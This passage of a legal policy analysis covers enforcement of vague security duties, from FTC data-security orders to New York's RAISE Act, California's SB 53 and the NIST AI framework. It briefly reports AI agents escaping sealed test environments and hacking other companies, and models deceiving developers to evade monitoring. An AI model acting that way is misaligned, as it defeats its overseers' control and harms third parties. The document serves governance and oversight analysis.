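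Tjoflat then imagined the FTC trying to enforce this order. The agency tells a judge that LabMD's programme lacks some measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and the FTC's equally qualified expert says it does. The order doesn't mention x, so the judge has no way to tell which expert has read it correctly, and the FTC cannot prove a violation. If the judge ordered LabMD to adopt x anyway, the judge would be rewriting the order at a hearing meant only to decide whether LabMD had obeyed it. The FTC could return later to ask for y, and then z, until the court was in effect managing LabMD's business for the agency.

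A court needs a more definite standard to punish contempt than to decide a negligence case, even though Tjoflat concluded that the FTC had taken its standard from the law of negligence. Judges and juries in negligence cases routinely choose between experts on reasonable care, but they are looking back at a particular injury and need only find that carelessness was more likely than not. A contempt court punishes disobedience, so it has to know what the order required. This difference also makes the two decisions compatible. The word "reasonable" was definite enough for Wyndham to know that a court might find its security unlawful, but not for LabMD to know what to install.

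The objection still has some force. A court could have left the order in place and refused to punish borderline cases, and letting anyone install any software would not have been a borderline case.

Tjoflat suggested that if the FTC's complaint had addressed only LimeWire, the agency might have won a narrow order to "eliminate the possibility that employees could install unauthorized programs on their computers." An inspector could check compliance with that order on any of the company's computers.

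LabMD fought its order, but most companies in FTC data-security cases settle. A company that signs a consent order gives up most of its chances to challenge the wording. If it later breaks the order, though, the FTC still has to persuade a court to penalise it, and a violation of vague terms would be just as hard to prove.

### The NIST framework as a command

The FTC's own staff had already given a good reason to doubt that ordering a company to follow the NIST Cybersecurity Framework would cure the vagueness. Companies had often asked whether complying with the framework meant complying with the FTC's requirements. In a blog post that the FTC announced in August 2016, the staff answered that the framework is not "a standard or checklist" and has no specific requirements, so "there's really no such thing as 'complying with the Framework'".

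The staff nevertheless liked the framework and matched the agency's past cases to the five functions it then had. Twitter had allegedly given almost all its employees administrative control of its system, which was a failure under Protect. The restaurant chain Dave & Buster's had allegedly failed to monitor its system logs for suspicious activity, a failure under Detect. Wyndham's failure to look for malware from an earlier attack came under Respond. The FTC sued Wyndham some twenty months before NIST published the framework, so the framework could not have been the basis of the charge.

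This is a sensible use of the framework, because an investigator who works through its functions is less likely to look only at the weakness the thief exploited. But suppose a court ordered the retailer to maintain a programme "consistent with" version 2.0, and its staff went on logging in with only a password. The two sides' experts would disagree about whether a password alone meets the framework's loosely worded outcome for logins, and the judge would face the same problem as in Tjoflat's hearing.

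### What the FTC changed

The FTC had used fairly standard language in its data-security orders since the early 2000s, but revised the orders in 2019, partly because of *LabMD*. Smith, then director of the agency's consumer-protection bureau, described the changes in *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020). The new orders add specific safeguards that address the failures alleged in the complaint, make outside assessors more accountable, and require companies to present their security programme to their board and have a senior officer certify compliance every year.

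Smith supported involving top management by citing research that associated an IT executive's involvement with a 35% lower probability of reported breaches. This is weak support for the board requirement, since companies that promote such people probably also take security more seriously in other ways.

Milch and Bieler (2020), in *A New Decade and New Cybersecurity Orders at the FTC*, observed that the newest orders had dropped reasonableness, but thought that its replacement did little to strengthen the agency's position. The FTC's order against GoDaddy, a website-hosting company with about five million customers, shows how much the drafting has developed since then. The FTC finalised it in May 2025 (MLex, *US FTC finalizes order with GoDaddy over data security failures*, 2025). The table sets some of the allegations in the FTC's *Complaint* beside the matching terms in its *Decision and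 Order*.

| Alleged failure | Term in the order |
|---|---|
| In September 2020, GoDaddy could see about 15,000 of roughly 450,000 devices | Within 90 days, keep central inventories that flag every asset running outdated or vulnerable software |
| In autumn 2019, it had 30,000 servers too old to receive security patches | Within 180 days, disconnect equipment running unsupported software; if that is infeasible, add temporary controls and write a timetable |
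| Until after a breach in March 2020, administrators could log in without a second factor | Within 180 days, require a second factor that resists phishing and doesn't rely on phone calls or text messages |
| From 2015, it ran one penetration test on each part of its shared hosting service | Run a penetration test at least every 12 months and scan for vulnerabilities every day |

A judge could decide most disputes about these terms from records. The order also requires GoDaddy to assume a high likelihood of unauthorised access and a high risk of harm to customers when it designs its safeguards. Experts would otherwise argue over these risks, but under the order GoDaddy cannot defend a weak safeguard with a low estimate of the probability in Hand's formula.

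Milch and Bieler's doubt still applies to other parts of the order. GoDaddy must maintain a "comprehensive" security programme and set "appropriate" limits on how often other programs can connect to some of its systems. If the FTC alleged a violation of either term alone, GoDaddy could call an expert to testify that its programme was comprehensive or its limits were appropriate, and quote *LabMD*.

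### Outside assessors

The FTC cannot inspect every company for the 20 years an order lasts, so it makes each company hire an outside assessor. Under GoDaddy's order, the company proposes an assessor, and an FTC official has sole discretion to approve or reject the choice. The first assessment covers one year and each later one covers two. According to Smith, the newer orders let the agency withdraw approval from an assessor who does poor work. But the company still chooses whom to propose, so an assessor who wants to be hired again has some reason to please it.

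The GoDaddy order requires the assessor to follow the profession's generally accepted standards, as New York's settlements do. Those standards govern how the assessor works, not how good the company's security must be. The assessor measures the company's security against the programme set out in the order, so the assessment would be vague if the programme were.

The FTC's order against GoDaddy requires the assessor to identify the documents, samples, tests and interviews behind each conclusion, explain why they were enough for a company of GoDaddy's size, and report the hours each team member worked. No finding may rely mainly on statements from GoDaddy's managers. The assessor must also follow up on weaknesses found in earlier assessments. Neither the assessor nor GoDaddy can use legal privilege or trade secrecy to withhold the assessor's documents from the FTC.

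However, GoDaddy has to send only its first assessment to the FTC automatically. It keeps the later ones and hands them over if the agency asks, so the FTC could go years without seeing a bad report.

The best-known failure of such an assessment involved Facebook's privacy programme. A 2012 FTC order required Facebook to have the programme assessed every two years, and the accounting firm PwC found the company's controls effective from February 2015 to February 2017. During that period Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users through an app developer. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

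Before it was under any order, GoDaddy had penetration tests and certifications that suggested its security was sound. The tests missed the poor separation between parts of its network and the badly secured connections that the FTC later alleged. GoDaddy also self-certified every year that it followed Privacy Shield, a programme for transferring European data whose principles include "reasonable and appropriate" security. The FTC separately charged that these claims were deceptive.

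### Drafting the complaint and the order

A complaint should allege particular failures and give the date of each, the system affected, and the harm that followed or was likely to follow. The FTC's complaint against GoDaddy is a good model. It alleges that GoDaddy kept some logs for only seven days although its own policy required at least a year, and that well-known, low-cost technologies could have fixed the failures. It also alleges that GoDaddy's practices were unreasonable "taken individually or together", so one proven failure may be enough. The FTC's earlier complaint against LabMD alleged only that the company's practices were unreasonable "taken together".

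The complaint against GoDaddy cites no NIST or CIS document. An enforcer that does cite one in a complaint should use it as evidence that the risk and the remedy were known, alongside earlier complaints and official guidance. The enforcer should charge the company with violating the statute. If the company publicly promised to follow a framework, the enforcer can add a charge of deception.

Each alleged failure needs its own command in the order, with a deadline and a scope. For the retailer, the main term could read: "Within 90 days, require a second authentication factor for every staff login to any system that holds customer records." An inspector can check that against an export of account settings. The order can also allow an equivalent safeguard with written reasons, as New York's settlement with Refuah and the GoDaddy order do. It should still include a general duty to run a security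 programme, because nobody can list every future risk, but the enforcer shouldn't count on winning penalties under that duty alone.

A complaint should cite the exact outcome or safeguard from the version of the framework that was current at the time of the conduct. An order should cite a framework item only if it is specific enough to check. For example, "CIS Controls version 8.1, safeguard 6.3, for all externally exposed applications" is specific enough. Citing only "the CIS Controls" would leave the parties to argue about which version and implementation group apply.

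The order should also provide for revisions to the framework. If it fixes one version for 20 years, the company may end up following obsolete advice. If it automatically adopts each new version, the publisher can change the company's legal obligations without asking the court or the company. A reasonable compromise is to keep the named version in force until the enforcer and the company agree in writing to a newer one, or a court approves the change.

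## What frontier AI laws allow an enforcer to judge

An enforcer can charge a company only with breaking a legal duty. In data security, that duty is usually reasonable care, and the two sides argue about what it required. By contrast, state laws on frontier AI (the most powerful general-purpose models) mostly require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, follow what they published, and report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed a stronger law in 2025 and replaced it in 2026.

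### The duty New York removed

The 2025 text of the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that committed a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. Before deployment, the developer also had to put in place "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of such harm.

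Judging whether a risk was unreasonable would have required something like Judge Hand's comparison, but with much less reliable estimates. Suppose misuse of a model could do $10 billion of harm, and a stronger safeguard would halve the chance of it for $20 million a year. The safeguard is worth its cost if the yearly chance of that harm without it is above 0.4%. If the chance is 1%, the safeguard prevents $50 million a year in expected harm, and if it is 0.01%, only $500,000. Two competent experts could easily give estimates that far apart, because insurers have claims data on stolen passwords but not on catastrophes caused by AI. An enforcer would therefore have relied heavily on outside benchmarks.

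The 2025 text would also have given the enforcer better evidence. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, and to keep the records for five years after the model's deployment ended. It would also have let the attorney general demand developers' safety protocols with almost no redactions.

The New York State Legislature replaced all of this in its 2026 amendment with disclosure duties close to those in California's SB 53. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists three changes: a new definition of the largest developers, lower penalties and a later start date. More importantly here, a comparison of the two texts shows that the amended Act no longer bans deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk. It also has no general duty of reasonable safeguards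 like the SHIELD Act's. A developer that published a weak but complete safety framework, described it honestly and followed it would not violate the Act just because a careful developer would have done more.

| | RAISE Act, 2025 text | RAISE Act, amended | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to limit the risk itself | Appropriate safeguards; no deployment that creates an unreasonable risk | No general duty | No general duty |
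| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with group revenue over $500 million | Same as the amended RAISE Act |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |

### Four grounds for a penalty

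The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer", one whose group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks.

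A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

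Under section 1427, the attorney general may sue a large frontier developer that:

- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the Act requires
- makes a false or misleading statement that the Act prohibits
- fails to report an incident as the Act requires
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Section 1427 also drops the 2025 text's provision for injunctions. The attorney general may still be able to get one under New York's Executive Law, which lets her seek a court order against repeated or persistent illegality in business.

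All four grounds apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, publish basic facts about each new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but section 1427 sets no penalty for those that don't. The attorney general would need another law to punish them.

Whether a document is "compliant" depends partly on whether it covers the required subjects. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. If one of the ten is missing, the attorney general has a simple case. If the framework covers a subject in two vague sentences, the parties will argue about what "in detail" means, and other developers' frameworks would be natural evidence. A detailed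 account of a poor practice is much harder to challenge, because the Act requires a description but sets no minimum standard for the practice.

### Where "reasonable" remains

The word "reasonable" appears four times in the operative text of the amended Act. One use requires the state's new AI office to take "all reasonable precautions" to protect developers' confidential reports. Another lets a developer propose a "reasonable schedule" for those reports in place of the usual three months. The other two could matter in an enforcement case.

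The first concerns misleading statements. The codified section, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), prohibits them but exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances." A developer's honest belief must therefore also be reasonable.

Suppose a developer announces that its model cannot meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon, but it tested only an early version, and later training made the model much better at biology. The managers may have believed the announcement, but the attorney general could argue that a careful developer would have tested again first, and could cite published testing guidance as evidence. The guidance would be a benchmark for whether the developer had a good enough basis for its claim, not for whether it should have released the model. If the developer had instead announced truthfully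 that it had tested only an early version, the attorney general would have no false statement to charge.

This could tempt developers to publish as little as possible. The Act limits this by requiring large developers to summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators whenever they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Leaving these out would be a violation on the first ground.

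The other use of "reasonable" is in incident reporting. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that one has. The second trigger prevents a company from extending the deadline by putting off its formal decision. If engineers see the decisive logs at 9 a.m. on Monday, the report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, even if the company's lawyers don't meet until Friday. Published guidance on incident response could help show what a competent engineer would have concluded from the logs.

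But the reporting period starts when the developer learns the relevant facts, and a developer that monitors its models badly may learn very little. Unlike the Sedona Conference's test for data security, this part of the RAISE Act doesn't cover what the developer could reasonably have known.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) mentions several cases in which AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies.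 It is unclear whether such an escape would be reportable in New York if nobody was hurt.

### How an outside standard can become binding

The first of the ten subjects a framework must cover is how the developer handles "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry consensus best practices". The Act names no standard. On a weak reading, a developer complies if it explains in detail why it adopted none. On a stronger reading, "incorporating" implies using at least one outside standard, so a framework that used none would be defective. Even then, the developer would choose which standard to use and how much of it to adopt.

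If a developer's framework commits it to following a particular part of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, failing to do so could violate the Act on the fourth ground, and falsely claiming to have done so could violate it on the second. This is probably the best way to use an outside benchmark under the Act. But it works only against a developer that made a definite commitment, and a sensible lawyer will prefer vaguer wording such as "informed by".

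The Act lets an outside document replace only one of its own duties, the duty to report incidents. The state's AI office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter. A developer that opts in complies with New York's deadline by meeting the federal standard, and violates New York law by failing to meet that standard. If the federal document required a report within 48 hours, a developer that opted in and reported after 60 hours would break New York law, even though 60 hours is within the state's own limit.

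### Unfairness and negligence

An enforcer who wants to argue directly that a developer's safeguards were unreasonable has to use a law other than the RAISE Act. The Act's duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, 2026).

The most promising other law is New York's recently expanded consumer-protection statute. Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026) explains that the FAIR Business Practices Act lets the attorney general, but not private plaintiffs, sue over unfair and abusive conduct as well as deception. It also removes limits state courts had placed on her, such as the requirement that conduct be "consumer-oriented". Its definition of unfairness closely follows the test the FTC used against Wyndham, which weighs actual or likely injury against benefits.

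The attorney general could use that test against a developer that released a model whose safeguards failed against a well-known trick. Expert guidance and other developers' practice would help show that the weakness was foreseeable and cheap to fix, much as they do in data-security cases.

The developer would have several good arguments. It is hard to prove that a rare catastrophe is "likely", so the theory suits frequent, smaller harms such as fraud much better than the disasters the RAISE Act addresses. A popular model also has large benefits to weigh against the injury. The developer could argue that it lacked fair notice, since New York has no series of published AI complaints like the ones that helped the FTC against Wyndham. It could also argue that the legislature passed a ban on unreasonable risk and then removed it, so the attorney general should not bring it back through a general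 statute. Section 1424 gives the attorney general a strong reply to that last argument, but a judge might still hesitate.

Injured people can't sue under the RAISE Act, but they can still sue for negligence, and the legislature's findings would help them. In one, the legislature describes frontier AI frameworks as "an industry best practice" that the major developers have already adopted. In another, it expects developers to take "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Findings don't create duties, but a plaintiff could cite the first as evidence of custom, as Trimarco did with safety glass. The developer would reply that the custom is to have a framework, which doesn't show that the missing safeguard was customary.

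A plaintiff must also show that the missing safeguard caused the injury. If a criminal used the model to plan an attack, the developer will argue that the criminal was responsible, and section 1427 expressly preserves that argument. Negligence law also compensates people only after they have been hurt, so it is a poor tool for preventing a disaster that could kill more than fifty people.

### California and Illinois

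California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first state law aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Morrison Foerster finds that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so a developer can use the same documents in both states. California doesn't require developers to register, but it protects employees who report dangers. New York's amended RAISE Act has no such protection, although Spangler notes that the state attorney general's office runs a whistleblower portal for technology workers.

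Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Policymakers who set rules too early may entrench bad ones, but waiting leaves the public exposed. California therefore lets developers design their own risk management, requires them to disclose evidence about it, and gives the government some power to check. This helps an enforcer even without a duty of care, because published frameworks and test summaries gradually create a record of what developers do.

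Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's clause matching the one in California's SB 53 requires a large developer only to describe how it handles "using third parties" to assess risks. Summaries of SB 53 can make it sound stricter than it is. For example, Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the frameworks must include independent assessments.

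Illinois does, under SB 315, enacted in mid-2026. The law also goes beyond California's on whistleblowers. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update employees monthly on what they reported, and send summaries to officers and directors every quarter.

The audits could be the most useful addition for an enforcer, depending on what the auditor measures. An auditor can produce evidence for a case about broken commitments by checking whether a developer followed its own framework. But judging whether the framework is good enough requires an outside benchmark, and runs into the difficulty the FTC had with assessors who measured a company against a vaguely defined programme.

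Developers have had to comply with SB 53 since January 2026, but its first year produced more argument about the law's reach than enforcement. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) mentions no penalty under SB 53. It says it is unclear whether any of the year's incidents, including an attack involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, had to be reported. It adds that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control comes from companies that chose to disclose them. Bauer-Kahan is promoting a bill to strengthen SB 53 and has a reason to stress its gaps, but SB 53 defines incidents narrowly enough to make her office's complaint plausible.

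### Proposals for minimum standards

On 15 May 2026, Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, introduced S10456, which would restore part of what the amendment removed. The bill would require the state's AI office to issue regulations by July 2028 setting minimum standards for developers' frameworks "in order to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk" (New York State Senate, 2026). The office would have to consider industry best practices, national and international standards and other jurisdictions' laws. It would also consult developers, academics and the attorney general, and review the regulations every year.

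The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Internet and Technology. If both houses don't pass S10456 before New York's current two-year session ends, it will lapse and a sponsor will have to introduce it again in 2027.

Under the 2025 text, an enforcer would have cited outside standards after the fact to show that a risk had been unreasonable. S10456 would instead have the office turn those standards into requirements beforehand, so a developer could look up what it had to do and the attorney general could compare the developer's framework with a published rule. EyeMed's two New York settlements suggest how much simpler a specific rule is to apply than a general duty.

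The case against the bill is that nobody may know enough yet to write good minimums. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute favours mandatory disclosure as a first step because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. A bad minimum could make developers spend money on obsolete tests, and if a minimum is lenient, developers might do no more than it requires. The yearly review would help with both problems if the office had enough expert staff to do it well.

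However, Ziosi's report also warns against delay, and transparency does not fix a poor framework that a developer publishes. A modest first set of rules might avoid the worst problems of both acting too early and waiting. For example, the office could require developers to test the version they release and record how they tested it. Such rules would stay useful longer than pass marks on particular tests.

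The office probably could not impose substantive minimums without a new law. Section 1429 lets it adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act and consider additional "reporting or publication requirements". It could probably define what "in detail" means, or require developers to send it more information. According to Spangler, Governor Kathy Hochul has suggested that the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI. A rule requiring one would be easy to challenge, because the Act's list of duties does not mention it.

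California's legislature is considering similar proposals. Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, introduced on 7 December 2026, would make developers assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. The state would assign evaluators to work inside the largest developers, and its emergency-services office could issue emergency orders to contain an incident. The bill would also cover the recent losses of control and cut the reporting deadline to 24 hours, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The evaluators would give an enforcer far better evidence than published summaries do, but would still need a way to decide whether an assessment was good enough.

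State senators introduced a separate package the same day. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that it includes safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on AI that improves itself.

### New York's two enforcement bodies

New York has divided the work between a prosecutor and a registry, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in the Department of Financial Services. DIGIT writes the rules and receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. In September 2026 Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened its registration portal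 on 10 November.

Large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027 and share the cost of running the office, DIGIT. DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to register, or about $365,000 a year, which a company of that size could easily afford. Only the attorney general can seek penalties on the four grounds in section 1427, and must do so in court.

On 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a team to do this, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET). *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and also work on privacy, cybersecurity, scams and laws on chatbots. Its lead, Cristy Phillips, was special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. Having one team for all these laws should make it easier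 to combine a RAISE Act charge with one for unfairness or deception.

The attorney general will depend partly on DIGIT for leads. DIGIT must consider passing incident reports and risk summaries to her, but it doesn't have to do so. These reports are exempt from New York's public-records law. The exemption protects trade secrets and security details, but it also prevents other developers from learning from the reports what went wrong. Starting in 2028, DIGIT must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about incidents. If the state published these yearly reports and they were detailed enough, they could eventually do for AI what the attorney general's 2023 guide did for data security.

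### Federal efforts to displace state law

President Trump's December 2025 executive order opposes state AI laws that conflict with its "minimally burdensome" national policy. Spangler reports that the order set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. Fox-Sowell overstates the order's legal effect by describing it as a ban on states enforcing their AI laws, since a president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order. Unless a court blocks the RAISE Act or Congress overrides it, developers have to comply with it from January.

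The main practical objection to state laws is that a developer can't train a different model for each state. A post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, notes that a training run can take months and argues that vague and contradictory state laws would affect models used nationwide. This objection is serious for state rules on how to train a model, but much weaker for the amended RAISE Act and SB 53, because one published framework can satisfy both. It would apply more strongly to S10456 than to the Act it would amend, especially if New York's minimums differed from another state's.

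Some developers want Congress to adopt the states' approach and then override the states' own laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one such plan, published by OpenAI in June 2026, which would write the substance of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into federal law. Developers would keep roughly the disclosure duties they already have, but New York could not add minimum standards later.

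Congress hasn't passed such a law. A bipartisan proposal, the Great American AI Act, was still a discussion draft in November 2026, according to Fox-Sowell, and a coalition of state lawmakers had urged Congress to reject it. A narrow federal law might override only statutes written for frontier AI and leave the attorney general her general power over unfair and deceptive practices. A broad one could also remove that power wherever the conduct involved an AI model.

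## Testing AI safeguards against the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

California and New York require large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, and the best-known American standard for AI is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Texas and Montana refer to it in their laws, as Colorado did in its repealed act. An enforcer trying to show that a developer had tested a model carelessly would probably look there first. The framework covers the right subjects but leaves nearly every hard decision to the developer.

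### The framework and its 2024 profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions with a total of 72 subcategories.

| Function | What the organisation does | Subcategories | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and assigns responsibility | 19 | Govern 1.3: decide how much risk management is needed, given the organisation's risk tolerance |
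| Map | Works out what the system is for and what could go wrong | 18 | Map 5.1: record the likelihood and size of each possible impact |
| Measure | Tests and monitors the system | 22 | Measure 2.6: show that the system is safe and that its remaining risk is within the tolerance |
| Manage | Decides what to do about the risks | 13 | Manage 1.1: decide whether development or deployment should go ahead |

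An organisation using the AI Risk Management Framework writes its own Target Profile, as it would under NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and may choose which subcategories to apply. NIST warns that the AI framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist". It is firmer about when to test, saying that AI systems "should be tested before their deployment and regularly while in operation."

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, is a companion to the main framework, added in July 2024. It describes twelve risks of AI that produces text, images or code, from help with weapons to copyright infringement. It also suggests more than 200 numbered actions for managing them. For example, GV-1.3-007 is the seventh suggestion under Govern 1.3. NIST adds that not every action is relevant to every organisation.

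NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page says that version 1.0 is still current but under revision. NIST's *Executive Summary* notes that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those deletions could affect the category on workforce diversity, but they don't require NIST to change its suggestions about testing. A revision could also renumber everything, which is a more practical danger for an enforcer. An enforcer judging conduct from 2025 or 2026 should cite version 1.0 and the July 2024 profile by date, and check for a newer text before judging later conduct.

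### Three suggestions put to the test

To serve as a benchmark, a suggested action should show an investigator what evidence to look for, lead two competent assessors to the same answer, and identify careless developers. The table lists three actions an enforcer might choose, and its last column gives other suggestions in the profile that would make each one easier to check.

| Action | What NIST suggests | Evidence to ask for | Suggestions that narrow it |
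|---|---|---|---|
| GV-1.2-002, on testing before deployment | Policies for evaluating risky capabilities and the strength of safety measures, before deployment and afterwards, by insiders and outsiders | Dated policies, test reports, contracts with outside evaluators | GV-1.3-002: minimum thresholds for approving deployment; MS-2.7-008: check that fine-tuning has not weakened the safeguards |
| MS-2.7-007, on red-teaming | Attack the system to see how well it resists misuse and several named kinds of attack | Logs of the attacks, staff hours, results and repairs | MS-1.3-003: testers who did not help develop the model; MS-2.8-002: a record of the testers' instructions |
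| GV-1.3-007, on halting | A plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses "unacceptable negative risk" | The plan, its date, the name of the person who can invoke it, minutes of any decision | MG-2.4-004: specific criteria for deactivating a system |

On a literal reading, the action on testing before deployment calls only for policies. Two assessors would agree on whether a developer had such policies, but could easily disagree about whether it had tested the right capabilities or given outside evaluators enough time. A careless developer could pass by writing a good policy, even if it asked its model only fifty easy biology questions and hired an outside evaluator for just two days.

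Adding thresholds is of limited help because the developer chooses them. Suppose one developer requires its model to refuse 80% of dangerous requests in a test, and the model refuses 82%. A second developer requires 99% but releases its model even though it refuses only 97%. Only the second developer has broken its own rule, but its model complies with just 3 in every 100 dangerous requests, while the first developer's model complies with 18. An enforcer who checked only whether each developer had met its threshold would wrongly charge the second rather than the first.

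The suggestion about fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, is much more useful because two assessors would have little to disagree about. A developer that tests an early version, trains the model further and releases it without another test has not followed the suggestion. An investigator can prove this by comparing the dates of the last safety test and the last training run.

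Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. NIST's suggested action names particular attacks, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds the model instructions that make it misbehave, and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with its training data. Assessors can therefore agree on which attacks a developer tried, but the profile doesn't specify how hard the testers should have tried. A developer could spend an afternoon on each attack, using tricks that have been public for two years, and truthfully report that it had covered NIST's list. The action also covers only assessing resistance to the attacks, so a developer could complete it without repairing the weaknesses its testers find.

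An enforcer also has to choose carefully among the red-teaming suggestions. NIST labels this one as relevant to information security, bias and dangerous content, but not to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For a case about biological weapons, MS-2.6-007 is the better citation because it carries the weapons label. In it, NIST suggests that developers regularly evaluate how users might get around a system's safety measures.

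GV-1.3-007 is the easiest of the three to check, because a developer either has a plan or doesn't, but it is also the easiest to satisfy without doing anything useful. A one-page memo saying that the chief executive will consider a pause if the risk becomes unacceptable would fit the wording. Two assessors would agree that the memo was a plan but might disagree about what risk should trigger it. NIST also doesn't say in GV-1.3-007 that the developer must follow the plan. The neighbouring suggestion about "specific criteria" for deactivation is better, because an investigator can compare written criteria with what the developer knew on a given day.

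All three actions are more reliable for identifying a developer that did nothing than one that did the work badly. Ignoring them is therefore decent evidence of carelessness, but a developer's claim to have followed them does little to show that it was careful.

### The argument that developers are already in breach

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) makes the strongest claim for the framework's legal weight. It argues that American negligence law already gives voluntary AI standards some force, and that many frontier developers may be breaching their duty of care because they have no plan to halt.

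Kierans and colleagues start from *The T.J. Hooper*, in which Judge Hand held that a whole trade can fall short of reasonable care, so a developer can't excuse itself by pointing out that its competitors have no plan to halt either. They argue that courts would presumably regard NIST's practices as reasonable, because the agency has a reputation for even-handedness and developed the framework through public consultation. NIST lets organisations apply the framework according to their needs and resources, but frontier developers talk openly about grave risks and spend heavily on computing, so most or all of it should apply to them. If so, a developer without a plan to halt has breached its duty and is liable for any damage the omission causes.

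They describe tugs without radios as common practice in 1928, but Hand found no custom either way. His actual reasoning suits their argument better, because an enforcer would only have to show that a few developers had serious plans to halt.

The step from NIST's suggestion to a legal duty is weaker. The same profile suggests that organisations verify their carbon-offset programmes and record human images in their AI products' interfaces. Nobody thinks a developer is negligent for skipping those, so an enforcer needs a reason to treat GV-1.3-007 differently. Hand's formula supplies one. Writing a plan takes perhaps a few weeks of senior people's time, which is a small burden compared with the harm a dangerous model could do. But a plan lowers the risk only if somebody would carry it out, and that could cost a developer billions. The developer's lawyer would say that the enforcer had weighed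 the benefit of halting against only the cost of writing the plan.

Kierans and colleagues also quote a commitment that the White House obtained from the companies in 2023. The companies agreed to work towards sharing information about risks, and the text gives NIST's framework as an example of a "forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards. This is narrower than a commitment to follow NIST standards, which is how Kierans and colleagues describe it. An enforcer could cite it to show that the companies knew about the framework, but it isn't a promise to follow each of the framework's suggestions.

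The factual claim rests on a 2024 survey of the developers' public policies, and Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may have had unpublished plans. An investigator with a subpoena could quickly find out whether they did, but causation would be harder to prove. If nobody at the developer had seen any sign of danger before a criminal misused the model, a plan to halt would not have prevented the misuse, just as a bargee aboard the *Anna C* could not have kept the barge from breaking loose. The missing plan matters most when staff did see warning signs and nobody knew who had the authority to stop the release.

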